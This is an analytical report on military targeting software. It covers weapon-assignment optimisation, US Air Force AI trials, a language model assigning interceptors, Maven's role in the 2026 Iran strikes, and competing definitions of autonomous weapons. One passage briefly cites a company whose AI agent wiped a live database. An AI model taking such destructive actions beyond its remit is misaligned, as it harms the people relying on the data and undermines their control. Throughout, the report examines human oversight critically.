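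They measured success by the matrix's spectral norm, the largest response it can give to an input of a standard size. The theoretical maximum is 1. The norm peaked at 0.605 in round 226 and fell to 0.427 by the end. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the agents converge on the best value.

The choice of measure is a bigger problem. Zhao and Zhou claim to have optimised the kill web against any adversarial input, but the spectral norm measures only the response to the input that the matrix handles best. A web that responds to one kind of threat with strength 0.9 and to another with 0.1 has a norm of 0.9. A web that responds to both with 0.5 has a norm of only 0.5, yet a commander who did not know which threat was coming might well prefer it.

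The program's matrix seems to have this weakness. Each of the four weapons has a weight between 0.13 and 0.19 with the first platform, and no more than 0.07 with either of the others. An enemy who destroyed the first platform would therefore do far more damage to this web than one who destroyed the second or third, although Zhao and Zhou list load balancing and distributed lethality among the method's benefits.

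They did not simulate a battle or compare the result with a conventional kill chain or another algorithm. The design includes no step for human approval. Command is one of the ten elements, but it is linked only to the two sensors and not directly to any weapon. The output is a set of weights, which would become orders if an armed force let them control which unit passes a target to which weapon. Someone would then have to add a point at which the commander could intervene.

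### Dividing weapons among targets

Once a force has a working network and a list of targets, it can treat the choice of weapons as a problem in arithmetic. The usual aim is to minimise the total value of the targets that are expected to survive:

surviving value = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is the value someone has put on target i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys it. The formula multiplies each target's value by the chance that every weapon assigned to it fails, then adds up the results. It assumes that one weapon's failure does not make another's more likely.

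Suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 6. Weapon A would destroy the first with a probability of 0.8 and the second with a probability of 0.5. For weapon B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. If A attacks the first target and B the second, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.8. The table compares all the ways of using both weapons, then repeats the comparison with the second target worth only 1.

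| Assignment | Second target worth 6 | Second target worth 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A on the first, B on the second | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| B on the first, A on the second | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Both on the first | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Both on the second | 10.9 | 10.15 |

With the lower value, the best plan is to send both weapons at the first target and none at the second. This plan becomes the best one when the second target's value falls below about 1.7. Whoever sets the values therefore strongly influences the result, as with the weights in a design score.

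The formula does not account for whether an attack is lawful. If recognition software has mistaken a bus for a launcher and given it a value of 10, the optimiser will find an efficient way to destroy the bus. Under the basic formula, holding fire also never improves the score, because adding a weapon can only lower the surviving value or leave it unchanged. That changes only if someone adds a penalty for using ammunition or causing harm.

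An optimiser can, however, respect a limit that a person has set. Suppose a legal adviser rules out weapon B against the second target because there are houses nearby. The best remaining plan sends both weapons at the first target and leaves 6.8 instead of 3.8. The software can calculate how the restriction affects the military result, but it depends on a person to notice the houses.

### Where the values come from

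In air defence, software often calculates the values as well. *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (Truter, 2016), a South African thesis on systems that evaluate threats and assign weapons, uses measures such as an aircraft's distance, course and altitude, and how close it will pass to the defended site. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes an attacker's capability from its intent, and estimates intent from factors such as heading, speed and altitude. An airliner descending towards an airport next to an air base might score fairly high on several of these measures, so the system depends on an earlier step to identify it as an airliner and remove it from the list.

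The defender must also decide what to minimise or maximise. Naeem and colleagues contrast the formula above, which counts surviving attackers, with one that counts surviving assets. Suppose two missiles are heading for each of two airfields, a single hit would destroy an airfield, and the defender has two interceptors that never miss. If all four missiles have the same value, stopping any two scores the same under the first formula, so the defender might stop one at each airfield and lose both airfields. Under the second formula, the best choice is to stop both missiles heading for the same airfield, which saves that airfield. The second formula is clearly better here, but it relies on correct predictions of where each missile is going, and Naeem and colleagues warn that the strategy is very sensitive to uncertain data.

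The number of options grows quickly with the number of weapons and targets. If each of 20 weapons can attack any one of 20 targets, there are about 10^26 possible assignments. Large problems therefore call for approximations, and Truter uses a genetic algorithm. It searches for good pairings of weapons and targets but does not choose which units belong to the network.

In the systems that Truter describes, the software suggests assignments on a screen and a human operator turns them into orders. Naeem and colleagues also call their method decision support, but their algorithm does not include this human step. It proposes a threat first to a defended site and then to one of the site's weapons. Each accepts or refuses under fixed rules on matters such as workload, and acceptance completes the assignment. People may still exert control through a status such as "free to fire" or "on hold", which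 officers presumably set. If no operator reviews the result, setting that status is the last human decision before the weapon receives its target.

Truter notes that the workings of systems in service are usually secret, so published algorithms may be a poor guide to where those systems stop for approval.

### Battle managers against software

In July 2025 the US Air Force tested newer tools for this task alongside the people who do it now, in a Las Vegas experiment called DASH 2. It invited six companies and a team of its own programmers to help air battle managers choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The tools produced ranked lists, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

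The software was much faster, but officials gave different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the effort, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said it took about eight seconds rather than 16 minutes (about 120 times as fast) and produced ten options rather than three. They may have been describing different tools or trials.

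Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is more than any battle manager could read. In practice, a battle manager would look at the top of the list, so how the solutions are ranked matters more than how many there are.

The quality of the software's recommendations was less impressive than their speed. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Claude said the software had proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A battle manager who knew the weather could catch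 that mistake. DefenseScoop lists the risk to civilians among the things battle managers consider, but this does not show that any of the tools scored it.

A second comparison, DASH 3, took place in September 2025 and covered complete courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the plans made by people. The Air Force had deliberately given the participants unfamiliar problems involving several services, and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had already reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use them. The result is good evidence that software can process a long briefing better than a stressed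 officer can, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with experienced staff working on familiar problems with their usual equipment.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Developers could write a program for each of the other steps. In DASH 2, a recommendation became a decision when the battle manager chose it from the list. In a chain of 13 programs, each could pass its top result straight to the next, and an officer who approved the final plan would also be approving 12 earlier choices. The Air Force is already making it easier to connect such programs. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later experiment used government-owned software to connect competing companies' tools, and that the Air Force plans to move successful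 tools to its classified networks.

### A language model as the assigner

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to assign interceptors to targets. In their simulation, ten interceptors defended three sites against ten incoming targets. At each decision time, a program sent the model the distances, closing speeds and threat levels, the priority of each site, the time left before each target arrived and the previous assignment. The model returned ten numbers, one for each interceptor in order. A 7 in third place, for example, meant that the third interceptor was assigned to target 7.

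The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 seconds. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that three conventional methods performed similarly, but they give no figures for the comparison. They tested only one two-dimensional scenario, in which the targets took no evasive action.

The conventional methods may also have been a weak basis for comparison. They add up a score for each pairing of interceptor and target, and the paper's formula for that score includes the target's threat level and its relevance to the mission. When ten interceptors each take a different one of ten targets, every target is counted once, so these two terms add the same amount to every possible assignment. If the methods used the formula as printed, they therefore ignored the targets' priorities when choosing an assignment.

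It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. The first assignment came from a conventional method or a random draw, and Autenrieb and Ostermann instructed the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. A run that kept a good first assignment throughout would have been a useful comparison, but they do not report one. They stress that the model needs no numerical weights, but their instructions include preferences for short distances and for protecting important sites. It is harder to check how much such an instruction affects the model's output than to read a weight in a formula.

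The paper also describes the model as more interpretable. According to the short explanation in its example response, the model has reassigned interceptors 4 and 8. But the ten numbers in the response are identical to the previous assignment in the example prompt. The example prompt and response may not belong together. If they do, the assignment did not change, and an officer who trusted the explanation would have been misled.

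Autenrieb and Ostermann call the method suitable for near-real-time decision support, but the design includes no officer. A program checks the format of the model's response, requests another if it is malformed, and falls back on a conventional method after repeated failures. The program also clips target numbers that are out of range, which would normally mean changing a 12 to a 10 when there are only ten targets. A mistake by the model could then become a valid instruction to attack target 10. The recommendation becomes an order when the new row passes the check, because the interceptors follow it immediately. An officer could approve each row first, but updates every second or two would leave almost no time to examine ten pairings.

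## Targeting networks in use in 2026

Most of the assignment tools described so far have run only in simulations, demonstrations and experiments, but the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the US armed forces, does similar work in war. Officials give it much of the credit for the pace of the American strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in one region or field) now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

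### One detection through Maven

When an American drone films a rocket launcher, Maven puts the video on one map with satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of the system. It cites a count of 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Analysts used to consult such sources on separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

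Computer-vision models search the video and put a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen. The models were trained on millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The analyst then checks the label and can catch a farm truck that the model has mistaken for a launcher. The analyst is less likely to catch a launcher that the model has missed, because the software is meant to save people from watching all the footage. Performance can also change in use. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

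The analyst nominates the launcher as a target by moving the detection into a targeting workflow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this in March 2026 with three mouse clicks, according to Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript of his talk. A person makes the nomination, but software may have suggested the target. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites several sources who told CNN that AI tools such as Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, flagged potential targets in the Iran war.

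Claude may not stay in Maven. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by requiring its suppliers to remove Claude from their military products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. A replacement model might flag different targets from the same data, even if the analyst's screen looked the same.

Maven next proposes and ranks units that could attack the launcher. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the criteria, and the Flecto transcript suggests that users can configure them. The tool is called the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", but it could rank units with a fixed formula, much like the invented market for bids above, or with a model trained on past assignments. No public document seems to show which it uses. A trained model would probably be harder to check.

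None of the reported criteria measures harm to civilians, but according to CSIS, Maven shows information about the civilian population in the same interface, so an officer can take it into account.

Accounts differ on who approves a strike. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user who selects a unit can also order the strike. Probasco describes a request that goes to the chain of command for approval. Both may be right, because the number of people who must approve a strike presumably depends on the commander's rules. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that users of such systems can also redesign their workflows, for example to run several steps in parallel.

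Once someone has approved an artillery strike, Maven sends the target data and the order to the firing unit through AFATDS, the system the Army already uses to command its artillery. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a source of delay and error but may also remove a chance for someone to notice that the coordinates are wrong.

| Step | What happens | Learned, rule-based or manual |
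| --- | --- | --- |
| Combine the data | Software puts many feeds on one map | Probably mostly rule-based |
| Recognise the object | Computer vision labels the launcher | Learned |
| Check the label | An analyst confirms or rejects it | Manual |
| Nominate the target | A user moves it into the workflow | Manual, perhaps after a language model's suggestion |
| Propose a weapon | An algorithm ranks the available units | Not public |
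| Approve the attack | A user or the chain of command decides | Manual |
| Send the order | Maven passes it to the artillery's system | Probably rule-based |

### Artillery in minutes, aircraft in days

Air strikes involve more planning. Staff have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft and a crew, then arrange tankers, escorts and radio frequencies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that the standard cycle for planned strikes therefore still takes 72 hours, and that staff have recently done much of the work on target lists in spreadsheets and slides. Commanders can attack unexpected targets sooner, but they keep only a few aircraft on call for this. If a general decides to hit several dozen of next week's targets tomorrow, the aircraft on call are too few, and it is too late to rewrite tomorrow's plan.

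This is hard to reconcile with a claim by Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran Central Command until 2025. He said his command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", Lyngaas reports. He may have been using "dynamically" loosely, or including weapons other than aircraft. The 72-hour figure also comes from published doctrine, and Central Command may work differently.

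### Scale and speed in the Iran war

In his testimony to Congress, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". He later said this took 38 days, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The average of about 342 targets a day fits an outside estimate by CSIS of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, quoted in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). CSIS puts the number for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, but does not name an official as its source.

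A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long anyone had to examine each target, because many teams work at once and staff may have prepared some of the targets long before the war. Estimating the time per target would require knowing how many people approved strikes and how many proposals they rejected, and neither number appears to be public.

The reported gains in speed also depend on what officials are timing. Stanley claimed in his testimony that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. Going from a day to a second is an 86,400-fold improvement, while going from a week to an hour is a 168-fold one. He was presumably describing different tasks, but he did not define either.

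The best-known staffing figure comes from Probasco, who found that in exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her team interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one exercise, so this is better evidence than a company's claim. But the corps was shooting at practice targets, and the report gives no error rates for either group. A cell dealing with deception, jamming and civilians might need more people.

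The often repeated figure of 1,000 an hour has a weaker basis. According to Probasco, army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Tom's Hardware later reported, citing another outlet, that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth had said Maven could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. Even if he did, generating that many recommendations would not mean that the Army had reached its goal of 1,000 good decisions.

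Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. In May, Stanley put it at over 50,000 and mentioned a four-fold increase without giving a starting date. These numbers don't measure how many people work on targets, because staff also use Maven for logistics, supply and budget data.

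Maven plausibly made the campaign faster, since it removes a lot of copying and searching. But the rate of strikes also depends on aircraft, ammunition and targets prepared before the war. The officials who credit Maven are responsible for it or want to expand it, and no independent evaluation of its use in Iran seems to be public. The totals count targets struck, whether or not they were correctly identified. In May it was still unclear whether AI had played a part in the strike on a school in Minab.

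Stanley himself has pointed to the supply of munitions as a limit that faster targeting does not remove. A targeting cell that works ten times as fast can use up the stock sooner. Defense One reports that the war exposed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock.

### The Pentagon's network of agents

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to do more of the searching that comes before a nomination. An agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, often in several steps without a new instruction for each. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are the named contractors.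 MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses include "predictive targeting", though officials did not explain what the agents would predict.

Officials say that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. Whether the first claim is true depends on what counts as selecting. Suppose the agents read 4,000 reports and present three options. The commander can choose one or reject them all, but she probably won't search the reports for a fourth. In the Maven demonstration a person picked the detection to pursue, whereas here software would narrow the options before the commander saw them.

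Official descriptions of the human role also vary. MeriTalk describes people in "supervisory roles", which could mean that they approve each action or only watch for mistakes. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but didn't define "critical". The revised targeting doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it.

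Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* sets out several concerns, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), however hard the task is. Sikka argues that if a task needs more computation than the model can do, the model will inevitably hallucinate, or produce a false answer. This is a good reason not to let a language model work out by itself which of 10^26 weapon assignments is best. It is a weaker objection to agents that summarise reports or pass hard calculations to ordinary software.

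Illia Pashkov, who runs a technology company, is more impressed by agents and says he has seen them do weeks of analysis in an afternoon. He worries about agents that run confidently with no log of their actions and no person responsible for them, and he mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. An agent that only prepares options cannot fire a weapon by mistake, but it could overlook a report that a building is now a shelter. The commander would have no reason to suspect the omission unless she could see which reports the agent had used.

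A defence intelligence official outside the programme called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and was pessimistic about governing all of them. Stanley had told Congress in May that more than 60,000 agents were already running on the Pentagon's general AI portal. Most presumably have nothing to do with targeting, although he said some give guidance on the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon promised to test Agent Network rigorously but published no test results with the announcement.

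### Ukraine and other users

In some networks, one country detects the target and another attacks it. Maven supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware. The American role in such a network ends once the Americans decide to share the coordinates and send them, and Ukrainian officers presumably decide whether to attack. The Ukrainians may fire without knowing which sensor or algorithm identified the target, and by then the Americans may not know what else is near it.

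Maven can now automate part of the decision to share material with foreign partners, according to CSIS's account of documentation from Palantir, the contractor. The documentation describes a tool that tracks disclosure rules, processes requests and automatically sends out material that may be released. There is no indication that the tool was in use for Ukraine in 2022.

Ukraine also has its own system, Delta, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group with Maven, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. They say these systems differ substantially but all use data, software and AI to draw on many intelligence sources and support military decisions, usually about targets. The grouping does not show that Delta connects a detection to a weapon as Maven does, or that Ukrainian units approve attacks in the same way.

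Janes reports that NATO has its own version of Maven, which supports models from the French company Mistral AI and from Meta. The alliance tested it through 2025 and in an exercise that ended in May 2026. The German general Ruprecht von Butler said that the software had automated the exercise's script and the opposing forces' responses. Automating these parts of a training exercise provides no evidence of how well the software handles real targets.

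## Criteria for telling decision support from autonomy

Maven and Agent Network leave a person at some point between the detection and the attack. Whether that makes them decision support depends on which criterion is used, and governments, the Red Cross and researchers have proposed several. All of these criteria give the same result in easy cases. A map of detections is decision support, and a missile that searches an area and dives on whatever matches its stored profile is an autonomous weapon.

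Other cases are harder to classify. A landmine kills without anyone's approval, but many mines contain no electronics. A program might sift 12 detections and show an officer a ranked list with only one entry, next to an "approve" button. Another program might announce a target and fire after ten seconds unless the officer presses "stop".

### The American directive

US policy rests on the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, cites the January 2023 edition, which suggests that it was still current when he wrote. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". Sari points out that an operator is by definition a person, so a second program that checked the first would not count as an operator.

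An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The criterion is therefore who selects the target. Software in a semi-autonomous system may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon, provided the operator keeps control over target selection. By this standard, the chain of four programs at Project Convergence was semi-autonomous, because the commander picked an option from Firestorm's list.

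The directive's list of permitted functions includes cueing "potential" targets and prioritising "selected" ones. Firestorm ranked its options before anyone had selected a target. This doesn't break the rule, because the list is open-ended, but the directive sets no limit on how far software may narrow the options before a person selects one. An officer who approves the only entry on a list has selected a target in the directive's sense, even if the software left out 11 other detections that she never saw.

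The word "intended" also affects how weapons are classified. The directive counts some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. If a farm truck has replaced the targeted launcher by then, the missile may hit the truck, but it still counts as semi-autonomous.

### The Red Cross definition

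The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its position of May 2021, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". In the ICRC's description, a person activates the weapon, which later triggers a strike when information from its sensors matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons in much the same way.

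A practical test under this definition is to ask the person about to activate a weapon what it will hit and when. The officer in the launcher case can answer, but a soldier laying a landmine can't. The mine's sensor is its fuse, and its target profile is a certain weight on the pressure plate, so it counts as a crude autonomous weapon.

The American directive explicitly excludes mines, so the question does not arise under it. Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, so whether a weapon uses a neural network does not determine whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous.

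Whether the user knows the target is a less reliable test for the program with a ten-second veto window. The officer may have time to read which vehicle the software has picked, so she can know the target without having chosen it. The program is still autonomous under the first half of the ICRC's definition, because it can apply force without her intervention. A user's ignorance of the target is better treated as a sign of autonomy than as the criterion for it.

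### The text agreed in Geneva

The main international definition comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, later described the adoption to delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to an agency report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries supported the text. Paragraph 25 characterises the weapons, and its wording changed several times before the group adopted the report.

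| Draft | How it described the system | What the system can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | "integrated combination" of weapons and components | Select and engage |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" of the same | Identify, select and engage |
| June 2026 | Weapons and "functionally integrated technological components" | Identify, select and engage |
| August 2026, chair's proposal | Components that "operate together" | Identify, select and engage |

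The first wording appears in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the second in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the third in Sari's article *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). An "integrated combination" might be a single missile, or a drone, a program at a command post and an artillery battery forty kilometres away together.

In the final week, the chair proposed replacing "functionally integrated" with "operate together". Germany, Norway, Belgium, Denmark and South Africa accepted the change the next morning, according to an automatic transcript of the debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel and South Africa seem to have welcomed it for opposite reasons. Israel called it a positive step because it found the old phrase ambiguous and potentially too broad, while South Africa liked the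 new phrase because it covered functions that a system performs as part of "a broader set of systems and capabilities".

South Africa's reading looks like the more natural one. A drone and a battery that belong to different services may not be integrated in any strong sense, but they operate together whenever one sends the other a target. The older phrase had probably gone by the time of adoption, although the transcripts do not recite the final sentence in full. A targeting network could fall under either phrase. (Whether to classify a network or its parts is a separate problem.)

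### Capability and the specific target

Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings behind paragraph 25, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations. Under those understandings, a system's characterisation depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of its primary function or the purpose engineers designed it for. The group had considered and rejected proposals to take these factors into account.

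Taken alone, this would make every Patriot battery an autonomous weapon, because each has an automatic mode even when its crew is using the manual one. But paragraph 25 of the draft, as quoted by Singapore, also excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". A Patriot crew in manual mode does this. The chair asked delegates to read the parts of the paragraph together, which would probably mean that the characterisation covers the Patriot in automatic mode but not in manual mode.

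Capability is harder to define when software can change overnight. The commander's part in DARPA's 2020 demonstration, for example, was probably easy to remove. A network presumably has the capability to fire automatically if it already has a setting for it, but not if it would need new code. A network that needs only an administrator's permission, which someone could grant in an afternoon, falls somewhere between.

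The exclusion has its own difficulty, the meaning of "specific group". The chair explained that it is a group the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system picks does not qualify. In the earlier debate, Norway gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road. It did not accept enemy fighters A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield as a group, even if the operator had determined each individually.

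Suppose analysts have confirmed 12 rocket launchers scattered along a front and approved all of them for attack, and software decides which ones to hit and when. The 12 might count as a specific group under the chair's explanation, which would put the system outside the characterisation, but they do not under Norway's, so the system stays inside it. Targeting staff routinely produce such lists, so the difference could affect many attacks.

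Some delegates also wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel had determined the circumstances or timing of the attack as well as the target. China objected that passively activated weapons date back to the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement. It feared that the extra condition would leave many weapons it regards as non-autonomous outside the exclusion. China was right that the condition would make the exclusion harder to meet. The chair's closing explanation contains no such condition.

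States also disagreed about the label "lethal". Israel and Greece wanted the paragraph to mention lethal force, while Belgium worried that this would leave out cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones. The December draft already covered uses that only damage objects or injure people, and the chair's final explanation supports this broader scope. A network that attacks only empty radar stations would therefore not fall outside the characterisation just because it kills no one.

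### Who picks out the individual object

Sari argues in the Lieber Institute article that it is misleading to treat "select" and "identify" as single acts. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target, build the profile and set the confidence level that a match must reach. He therefore asks which of these tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine.

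The decisive one is what he calls individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one that someone has found to be a lawful target. An army can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but that does not show whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a civilian vehicle, such as an ice-cream van.

His example of a weapon that does this itself is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. It aborts if the radar stops emitting. People have decided that such radars are targets, but the Harpy picks out the particular radar to attack. With Maven, the analyst who checks the yellow box around a vehicle picks out the particular target, if the video is good enough.

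Sari draws the line in the same place as the directive and the CCW exclusion, and this version also gives an investigator something definite to look for in a long sequence of programs. It is harder to apply when the officer's check is a formality. If she approves the only entry on her list without looking at the image, the software has in practice picked out the object, and an investigator cannot tell this from the system's design.

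He also wants the CCW text to drop the verb "identify". With three verbs, a state could argue that a token human contribution to one of them takes a weapon outside the characterisation. Suppose an analyst only confirms that 12 vehicles are launchers, and software then chooses one and fires. A literal reader could say that this system falls outside the characterisation because a person helped identify the target. Under the American directive, which uses only two verbs, it would be autonomous. Sari thinks that a machine whose targets people have fully identified is, for practical purposes, attacking preselected targets. That view is too lenient here, because labelling a vehicle a launcher is a different decision from ordering its destruction.

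### Phases and the path to harm

In their comparison for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun offer two further criteria, one of which is the phase of the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons act only in mission execution, where they identify, select and engage targets. Decision support can be used in every phase, from preparing target lists to assessing damage, though Blanchard and Bruun regard its use in setting overall goals as still more an aspiration than a reality.

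The phase in which a system operates only sometimes distinguishes decision support from autonomy. A program that only drafts a target list a week before the attack is not an autonomous weapon, but during execution both kinds of system are in use. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already marked as a target reaches a given place. Although it works on one named individual during execution, it is still decision support if an operator has to act on the alert.

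The other criterion is whether an error causes harm directly, as with an autonomous weapon, or through a person's actions, as with decision support. This criterion classifies the alert correctly and indicates where to look for a remedy. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun list limits on target types, duration and area, along with ways to intervene. For decision support, they ask whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. Being able to stop the system is little help to an officer who cannot tell that the list it gave her is wrong.

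Because a system such as the Patriot can move between the two categories, Blanchard and Bruun suggest looking at a system's operating conditions, who must authorise what, and its technical connections, including any connection to a weapon. The technical connections are easy to overlook. A program that only prints a ranked list cannot start firing even if a general relaxes the rules. Maven already sends orders to the artillery's own system, so it is much closer to a network that could fire after such a change, although crews presumably still have to load and fire the guns.

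### Ten levels and four functions

These criteria all sort systems into a few categories. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, proposes a finer measure for automation in general. It divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The scale for selecting decisions and actions has ten levels.

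| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program so determines |
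| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

Scoring each function separately shows differences that a single label hides. Parasuraman and his co-authors rate THAAD, an American missile defence system, fairly high on acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a decision, but low on carrying the decision out. A pressure mine is almost the reverse, since it does practically no analysis but explodes when someone steps on it, without an operator's involvement. In the launcher case, software does most of the analysis and, once an officer approves, transmits the order.

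The scale also accounts for how far a system narrows the list of options. Firestorm offered dozens, which puts it at level 2 or 3, depending on how many it had already discarded. A system that offers only one option is at level 4, or at level 5 if it sends the order when the operator presses "approve". The directive does not distinguish between these cases.

The levels only rank degrees of automation. Level 6 is not twice as automated as level 3, so averaging the four functions would be a mistake. A network with level 10 for analysis and level 2 for decisions would have the same average across those two functions as one with the levels reversed, but only the second could choose and launch an attack by itself. The scale also doesn't measure how well the system informs its operator. A single suggestion with a clear image, a map of nearby houses and the next-best option one click away is at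 the same level as one that gives only coordinates.

### Naming the system instead of the technology

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, think that much of the debate goes wrong before anyone proposes a criterion. "Military AI" covers programs for logistics, intelligence, target nomination, drone swarms and office work, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. They want critics and regulators to specify which system they mean, what it does and what could go wrong with it.

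MetaConstellation, a decision support platform from Palantir, combines image recognition, language processing and notifications. According to the company, the notifications follow rules set by the user. Clearview AI's facial recognition, another decision support tool, which the company offered to Ukraine, compares faces with a huge collection of pictures from the internet, and its reliability is unclear. Doubts about face matching are no reason to distrust a rule-based notification, such as an alert that a ship has entered a certain area.

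The advice fits the hard cases well, since the mine is autonomous without any AI. It also applies to decision support. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition of AI that includes learning from data and improving one's own behaviour, and a fixed formula for ranking weapons does neither. Maven's tool for proposing units may be such a formula. If so, rules that covered only "AI decision support" might miss it, even though it influences the officer as much as a trained model would.

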